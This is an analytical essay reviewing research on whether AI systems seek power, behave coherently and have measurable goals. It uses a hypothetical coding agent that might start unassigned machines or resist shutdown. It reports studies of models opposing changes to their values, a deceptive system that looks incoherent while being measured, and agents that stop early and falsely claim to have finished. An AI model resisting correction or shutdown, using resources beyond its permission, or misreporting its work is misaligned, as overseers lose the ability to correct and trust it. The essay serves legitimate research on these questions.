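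### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad concentrates on the theorem for optimal policies, but expects many of his points to apply to its successors. He first objects that the theorem doesn't establish the conclusion people draw from it, because avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. In the theorem, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in that sense. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. This objection matters less for the coding agent, because a company would want to know if its agent resisted being switched off, even if humanity was in no danger.

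His second objection is that redrawing the model can reverse the prediction. Someone could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The same theorem then implies that at least as many reward functions favour going to Dreamland as going anywhere else. If this prediction is correct, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much alike, then counting states was not a good way to predict behaviour.

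The second possibility seems much more likely, and it is a serious problem for the theorems. Whether the coding agent could return to 20 activities or 2,000 depends on how finely we describe what it does. The finer description raises the lower bound on the share of goals that avoid shutdown from 95 to 99.95 per cent, although the agent is the same. A defender could reply that some descriptions are better than others because they match the distinctions the system itself makes. But then we would have to look inside the system, or at its training, to identify those distinctions.

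Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these numbers swapped would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime but does very little to increase the chance that he commits one. Similarly, an agent's preference for shutdown over harming people need not be a matter of luck if its training reliably produces that preference.

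This is a good objection to treating the share of rearrangements as a probability. Krakovna and Kramar partly avoid it by excluding goals that training would have penalised, and they could reply that training doesn't determine a system's goals in situations unlike any it contained. But people also meet situations unlike any in their upbringing, and they don't respond with randomly chosen values. We have to study AI systems to find out whether they do.

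### A result that would settle the question

Researchers could test the share n/(n + 1) by training several hundred small agents to the same score, varying only what developers ordinarily leave to chance, such as the initial weights and task order. They would then put each agent in a situation unlike its training, where it could accept shutdown or continue with any of n activities, and repeat this with different values of n. If training picks at random from the goals that fit, at least 67 per cent of the agents should avoid shutdown when n is 2, and at least 95 per cent when n is 20. Most should also accept shutdown if the researchers replace the off state with a large enough Dreamland.

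If the results followed this pattern, researchers could use counting to predict what trained agents do, whether or not anyone could find a utility function inside them. If instead the share that avoided shutdown stayed about the same as n changed, but shifted when the researchers changed the content of the training, the theorems would be mathematically correct but wouldn't help predict how trained systems behave. To forecast whether the coding agent would let an engineer switch it off, its developers would then have to measure which responses their own training tends to produce.

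## Whether capable systems behave coherently

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to become more coherent as they become more capable, and Grace thinks there is at least some pressure in that direction. Researchers have now tested language models for this, with results that seem to conflict. Part of the reason is that they use "coherent" for three different things:

- Consistent answers: the system responds in the same way each time it meets the same question.
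- Consistent preferences: a single ranking of outcomes fits all the system's choices.
- Keeping to a task: the system works towards the same result over many steps, whatever goes wrong.

A system can respond consistently, keep to a task, or have preferences that carry over from one task to the next without doing the other two. If the coding agent finished every repair but started the twenty machines only on some nights, it would keep to its task without responding consistently. Predictions of power-seeking depend less on consistent responses than on the other two properties. Keeping to a task gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown only until the task is done. A more lasting reason would require preferences that carry over between tasks.

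### The hot mess theory

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, or are more of a "hot mess". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey behind this idea. Four people listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. In each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

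The impressions of so few people are weak evidence, and the question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical essay by the LessWrong user RobertM, points out that an intelligent agent can skilfully pursue many complicated and unrelated goals, so a simple utility function will describe it badly even if its efforts don't conflict. If coherence means fitting a simple utility function, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. Another commenter thinks Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is much more capable now. Becoming less coherent in this sense doesn't stop an organisation from gaining power.

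### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models by asking whether a model that makes a mistake makes the same mistake every time. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues compare bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal and variance to an industrial accident.

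Suppose a coding agent attempts the same repair many times and passes a software test in a fraction p of its attempts. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). An agent that passes 3 times in 10 has an error of 0.7, with 0.49 from bias and 0.21 from variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.3.

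The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems; MMLU, which covers general knowledge; SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software; and a set of safety questions, including some about being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

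Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one example from the paper, chosen because it was extreme, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection in almost every attempt.

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more coherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

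In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias again fell faster than their variance. This suggests that they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability, so it tells us little about a capable system with a wrong goal.

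Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. They add that AI systems could still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained them to have.

### What the critics found

RobertM mainly objects that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. Suppose one model has a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001. Its squared bias is 10⁻¹², so its total error is about 0.001 and its error-incoherence is 0.999999999. Another model with a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1 has 500 times as much error but an error-incoherence of only 0.2. The first model almost always succeeds, so if it were trying to do something harmful, it would be much more dangerous than the second, even though its rare failures are random.

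The software test has the same problem. Its error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p, the share of attempts that pass. The measure therefore rates an agent that passes nine times in ten as more incoherent (0.9) than one that passes once in ten (0.1).

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar effect in multiple-choice questions. They invented sets of nine answers and scored them with the original study's code. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the share of answers that differ from the most common one:

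| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Differ from most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 11% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 67% |

If a model's most common answer is correct, nearly all of its error counts as variance rather than bias under this method. Error-incoherence can therefore rise as models become more accurate, even if they change their answers less often.

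Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, the largest model in each family (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) was less inconsistent than the smallest on all four measures. The result was the same on GPQA. This is good evidence that larger models answer more consistently, even on hard questions.

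The finding about longer reasoning is better supported. One commenter on RobertM's essay thought it was trivial, because harder tasks lead to more random mistakes but give no reason to expect more consistent misalignment. But Hägele and colleagues also split each model's answers to the same GPQA question at the model's median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were more incoherent in the half with longer reasoning. They got a similar result for SWE-bench attempts with more actions. Neither differences in difficulty between questions nor the link between error-incoherence and accuracy can explain this.

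However, this doesn't show that long reasoning makes models inconsistent. A model may reason for longer because it is already wavering between answers. Some questions may also have several answers that a long argument can support, but only one that a short argument can. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length isn't the cause.

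A reply on behalf of the original study agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for superintelligence. The revised version uses the term "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

It is still unclear what we can infer about a system's goals from inconsistent errors. One commenter argues that a capable system with a wrong goal would know the best way to pursue it, and so would fail in the same way each time. On this view, inconsistent errors would be evidence against such a goal. RobertM replies that a deceptive system could look friendly but incoherent while developers were measuring it. Errors on chemistry questions also provide little evidence about a model's goals, because nobody thinks the model gets them wrong on purpose.

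### Contradictions on clear questions

A model might vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. Graham and colleagues tried to rule out both explanations with 175 short questions that have a clear or high-stakes answer. One question is what the model would do if it discovered a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

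The 16 ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, they took a single position in all 20 answers on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. Their answers to a smaller set of questions also stayed stable when the surrounding wording changed. For example, the models were asked whether they would quietly gain computing power or influence, and were told either that this was a safety evaluation or that the conversation was off the record. However, developers train models to answer many questions like these, so the results may not apply to situations that training didn't cover.

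Models trained on one narrow type of bad behaviour were much less coherent. When Graham and colleagues asked a model trained on insecure code who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself in 20 answers. On the persona account, this training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. But if the model switches between several characters, we can't predict its behaviour by asking what any one of them would do. The training also made the model worse at mathematics, so some of the contradictions may come from a loss of ability.

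### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Tests of preferences have given stronger support to Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and looked for a utility function that fitted the answers.

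Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because models don't always make the same choice. The probability that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The utilities fit well if they correctly predict choices that the researchers did not use to calculate them.

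Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. Cyclic preferences fell below 1 per cent of the sampled triples in the largest models. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the results bear directly on power-seeking. In 20 invented scenarios, one starting situation was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. Larger models' utilities for the starting situations were closer to what we would expect if the models valued those situations for their likely outcomes. Models also moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this didn't change with size. Larger models were more strongly opposed to coercive power, but also to having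 their own values changed. If these preferences guided what models do, developers could predict behaviour from a utility function that nobody had written into the network.

### Whether these preferences survive changes in wording

The models had to choose A or B, so they couldn't express indifference or show the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to similar comparisons, and GPT-4o chose it every time. Some of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore have come from forcing the models to choose.

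Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences change sensibly when the options do. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. Each version then competed with 30 other statements. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should be at least as likely to choose an improved version of it, so its rate of choosing the outcome should never fall between one version and the next. The table gives the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models kept the full order:

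| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more consistent, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict because a drop at any of the six steps counts as a failure. A model that got each step right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, would keep the full order in only about 74 per cent (0.95⁶) of comparisons. The low scores are therefore compatible with mostly orderly preferences. The lack of steady improvement with size is harder to reconcile with the earlier results.

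Asking models for dollar amounts can reveal inconsistencies that a choice between two options would hide. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The answers were inconsistent, and no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

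### Whether these preferences guide action

A model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven models and predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had left out. They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays, grant proposals and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome highly in half the cases and low in the other half.

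Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work for the highly ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the work either. The models could have done better, since judges preferred their work 76.8 per cent of the time when they were simply urged to make a strong effort. They also took the sponsor into account, doing worse work when it would fund something harmful.

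This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't affect how hard these models work. But the coding agent is choosing whether to start the twenty machines, not how hard to work. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and the requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The result about refusals may be the closer comparison for the coding agent. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, so their study can't show whether preferences matter more as capability grows.

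### Keeping to a long task

Models have improved most clearly at long tasks. One commenter on RobertM's essay found it absurd to suggest that capable agents become less coherent, given that the AI industry is trying to do well on a measure of long tasks from METR, an evaluation organisation. As of late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

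An agent that regularly finishes long tasks must notice many of its errors and return to what it was trying to do, as Soares predicted. Even an agent with a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step will complete a 500-step task only about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰) if it never repairs its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues likewise note that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it.

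The models still have lapses. The Redwood Research essay from April 2026 described models that stopped early on long tasks and claimed to have finished. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions also had more varied results. But an agent doesn't need to be perfectly coherent to gain power. Another of RobertM's commenters suggests that a more intelligent but less coherent agent could permanently disempower a more coherent one, because its abilities would make up for the waste from its incoherence.

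There is much less evidence that this persistence extends beyond the task. One commenter observes that people get better at their individual projects without those projects adding up to a single larger one. Language models may be similar. Trhlik and colleagues (2026), cited by Graham and colleagues, found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task. The evidence supports predicting that the coding agent will keep trying to repair the software and may look for more computing power to do so. There is much less support for predicting that it will keep the credentials for some purpose of its own.

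### An experiment across tasks

Researchers could test whether capable systems behave coherently by offering them the same trade-off in many different tasks. They would take several models with similar training but different capabilities, and give each one ten kinds of long task, such as repairing software, cleaning data and planning deliveries. They would tell the model that an hour saved is worth the same amount in every task, and occasionally offer it extra machines that would save an hour for a price. They would vary the price and the wording, let the model ask for guidance, and run each task at least 30 times. From the results, they could find the highest price each model will usually pay to save an hour in each kind of task.

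Suppose a small model pays up to $40 to save an hour when repairing software but no more than $5 when cleaning data. It will sometimes refuse to buy an hour for $6 while cleaning data and then buy one for $39 while repairing software, so it could save the same time for $33 less. If a more capable model's limits are $22 and $18, it wastes much less, as Grace's argument predicts. The researchers could also offer the agent machines it has no permission to use and see whether it refuses them in every task.

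The link between competence and consistent preferences would gain strong support if models' limits and refusals became more alike across tasks as the models became more capable, including in kinds of task that training didn't cover. Developers could then use an agent's choices in some tasks to predict whether it would start the twenty machines in another. If more capable models finished more tasks but their choices still varied as much across tasks, competence would bring persistence without lasting preferences. Developers would then have to test the agent separately in each kind of work they planned to give it.

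## Whether goals can be measured

Even if a coding agent traded money for time in the same way in every kind of work, its developers would still want to know what it was aiming at. A language model has no stored goal they can look up, so they have to infer one from what the agent does or look for traces of one in the network. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but critics doubt that any of them measures a property of the system itself.

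### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about the system's materials. From the design stance, we use knowledge of how the system works, such as using a chess computer's program to work out its reply to a move. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We ask what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

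*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, on Dennett's view, any object is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will behave rationally. We can do this without deciding whether it really has beliefs, and any goal we ascribe to it this way is an as-if goal.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions in three examples, two of them Dennett's. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description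 of it would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

### Agents and devices

We can compare such descriptions by asking how probable each one makes the behaviour we observe. Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and takes ten steps, all towards a piece of cheese. If a cheese-seeker moves towards the cheese with probability 0.9 at each step, and a random walker does so with probability 0.25, the evidence favours the seeker by:

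(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000 to 1

This result is less decisive than it looks because the random walker is a weak alternative. If the cheese was to the left, a device that steps left with probability 0.9, whatever is there, fits the ten steps exactly as well as the cheese-seeker. Another thousand steps to the left wouldn't separate them. To tell them apart, someone has to move the cheese to the right. If each hypothesis divides its remaining probability equally among the other three directions, one step to the right then favours the seeker by 27 to 1, and two steps favour it by 729 to 1.

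Orseau and colleagues compare whole collections of hypotheses in this way. A device, in their sense, is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent is a utility function together with a tendency to choose what maximises it. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. M_device is the same average for the device hypotheses. The test used paths through a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was directly in front of them, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Each agent tried to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes.

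| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | over 20 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The roundabout path gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is longer and the balloon was hard to reach. The random moves show a weakness of the method. It assumes that one of the two descriptions is right, so it favours one even though neither fits these moves well.

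In another test, the path led towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The test strongly favored the agent description when the hypotheses included agents that occasionally change goals. Without such agents among the hypotheses, it would have favored the device description by about a trillion to one. This matters for the coding agent, which gets a new task every evening. An observer who considers only lasting goals might conclude that it is a device, while one who allows for changing goals might conclude that it is an agent with a series of short-lived goals.

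If the agent starts the twenty machines, its developers could compare two explanations, that it wants working software and that it uses any credentials it finds. Both fit what it did, but they predict different behavior on a night when extra machines can't speed up the repair. The developers would therefore learn more from one such night than from many ordinary ones.

### A score for one candidate goal

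MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a particular utility function predicts a system. They imagine a system that pursues the utility function U with a certain reliability and is otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, it takes action a with probability:

p_β(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β represents reliability: at 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system almost always takes the best action. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is:

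MEG(U) = max over β of E[Σ (log p_β(a) − log(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The score measures how much better the best-fitting model of an agent pursuing U predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. At the best-fitting β, about 0.69, the imaginary mouse also chooses the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always chose the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

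A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They note that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it.

When a system's goal is unknown, researchers score the system against a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. The result depends on what those functions may refer to. Shah's construction implies that if they may refer to the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score. We would therefore learn little from scoring a coding agent on the text it outputs. Its developers would have to score it on something its actions affect, such as whether the software works or how many machines are running.

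The best-scoring goal may be narrower than the true goal. In one experiment, an agent had to reach any square in a target region. The agent's score for this true goal fell as the region grew, because more behaviors would have achieved it. But the agent always headed for the nearest squares, so it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching only those.

One of their theorems applies directly to power-seeking. If the agent's actions affect the repair only by changing how many machines are running, the agent must score at least as highly for goals about the number of machines as for goals about the repair. So a high score for machines does not show that the agent wants them for their own sake, since an agent that wants them only for the repair could score just as highly.

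The calculation also requires running many policies in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues have demonstrated it only on small grids. It would be hard to do this for everything a coding agent can type.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A low score may mean that a system doesn't pursue a goal, or that it does but isn't very good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's results with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

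GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. If the model's tower is 16.5 cm tall, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

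To estimate how well a model would do if it used its full ability, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In the tower task, models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong, so a good estimate required several. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated heights when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that accurate. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and building them despite random disruptions.

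Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something general about each model. In a test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what it could do.

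Current models are much better at long tasks, so these scores don't describe them. The distinction between ability and use is still valuable, but the method has two limitations. First, it measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that stopped measuring early may have been following another tendency from its training, such as keeping answers short. Second, Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources as well as capabilities. If the twenty machines count as available, an agent that leaves them alone because nobody gave it permission will score lower. The researchers recognise that many ethical principles depend on this kind of restraint, so developers should not assume that a higher score is better.

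### Many goals for the same behaviour

Methods that infer a system's goals from its behavior have to assume something about how the system turns a goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, so the observer can't identify the reward function without assuming something about the planner.

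For example, all these descriptions fit a coding agent that reliably repairs software:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action for its reward | Working software is good |
| Takes the worst action for its reward | Working software is bad |
| Ignores its reward and follows fixed rules | Everything is equally good |

We might hope to rule out the strange descriptions because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description:

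1. A short program can work out the policy from any planner and reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can also turn the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, plus a reward of zero. This pair is therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. The sensible description and its opposite are therefore about equally complex.

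The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible description is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about the planner or the reward, and that we can't get these assumptions from observing behaviour.

This is a serious problem for inferring what people value, which was their subject, but a smaller one for predicting behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and an observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation would have nothing left to predict. The ambiguity matters when we know only part of the policy, or when part of the system changes. If developers could repair the second agent's planner without changing its reward, for example, it would start to break software. But we know something about how developers make these agents, and there is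 no obvious reason why training that rewards working software would produce an agent that wants broken software and always fails to get it.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a similar result for goals and beliefs together. We can interpret every system as acting optimally for some goal, given some beliefs about its surroundings. Such an interpretation can be trivial. For instance, if we suppose a stone believes that nothing it does will affect its success, then whatever it does is optimal. An interpretation is more informative if it makes the system's behaviour the only optimal behaviour. The paper proves that such an interpretation exists for exactly the systems that never act at random, including a device that always turns left.

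In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say this casts doubt on whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. It does show that no sharp line separates them. But Orseau and colleagues ask which of two collections of hypotheses predicts a system better, and that question can have a clear answer even if any system can be described in both ways.

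### The missing cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a determined search looks the same as random wandering.

MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so every mouse in it is equally goal-directed. The formula from Everitt and colleagues gives 0/0 here, because full use of the mouse's abilities would achieve no more than random movement. An undefined score seems right, since the empty grid provides no evidence either way. One could put some cheese in the grid and see what the mouse does, or find out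 where it expects the cheese to be and see whether it goes there.

The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Or it might want cheese only if it can eat right away. For any goal we propose, we can add a condition that made no difference in the situations we observed. A test can distinguish between any two of these goals that would lead to different actions in some situation, but no series of tests can distinguish between all of them.

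Developers don't need to distinguish between all possible goals. For the coding agent, they need to distinguish "repair the software" from "repair the software using only assigned machines", which they can test by offering it unassigned machines that would help. They don't need to know whether it prefers to finish on a particular day. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the choice of which goals to compare depends on what the observer wants to predict, but once the observer has chosen, anyone can check whether the prediction is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful as long as researchers make their assumptions clear.

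An agent's goals are harder to measure from its behaviour when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it to mislead the other. An observer who modelled only the mouse that moved away would underestimate how much it wants the cheese. Companies increasingly run coding agents in teams, where observers could make the same mistake.

### Beliefs and plans inside a language model

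When a mouse misses the cheese, behavioural tests can't show whether it wasn't looking for the cheese or thought the cheese was somewhere else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) addressed this problem by combining behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, text maps of mazes and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

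The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal.

It also sometimes collected useless keys. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it picked up the key that lay on one of them in 67.3 per cent of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A coding agent could start extra machines out of a similar habit, and someone who predicted its behaviour only from the goal in its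 instructions would miss this.

To find out how the model represented each maze, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the maps decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. But some wrong moves would be right on any inaccurate map by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

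Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity at a single stage. It identified the next move 41.5 per cent of the time from activity before the model reasoned about the maze, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activity afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 per cent of cases, though guessing would do so in about 0.1 per cent. The model's activity therefore contained some information about its later moves, but not a detailed plan.

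A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. To check whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect, so it is still unclear whether the maps and plans they decoded cause the model's behaviour.

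### Planning in a Sokoban network

Stronger causal evidence comes from a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the network by reward alone, without programming it to plan. It earned points for placing boxes and finishing levels and lost a little for each step.

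Researchers found that a simple probe could read from a network's activity which way the network would push a box from each square. The probe was more than 90 per cent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. They then edited the activity so that the probe would read a different direction, and the network pushed the box in the new direction 49 per cent of the time. It often did not follow the edit when the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if any one of the three other directions worked. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

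The network's plan also became longer and more accurate when it had six extra rounds of computation before its first move, and these rounds increased the share of levels it solved by 4.7 per cent. The network had even learned to gain computation time by walking in circles before pushes that it couldn't undo.

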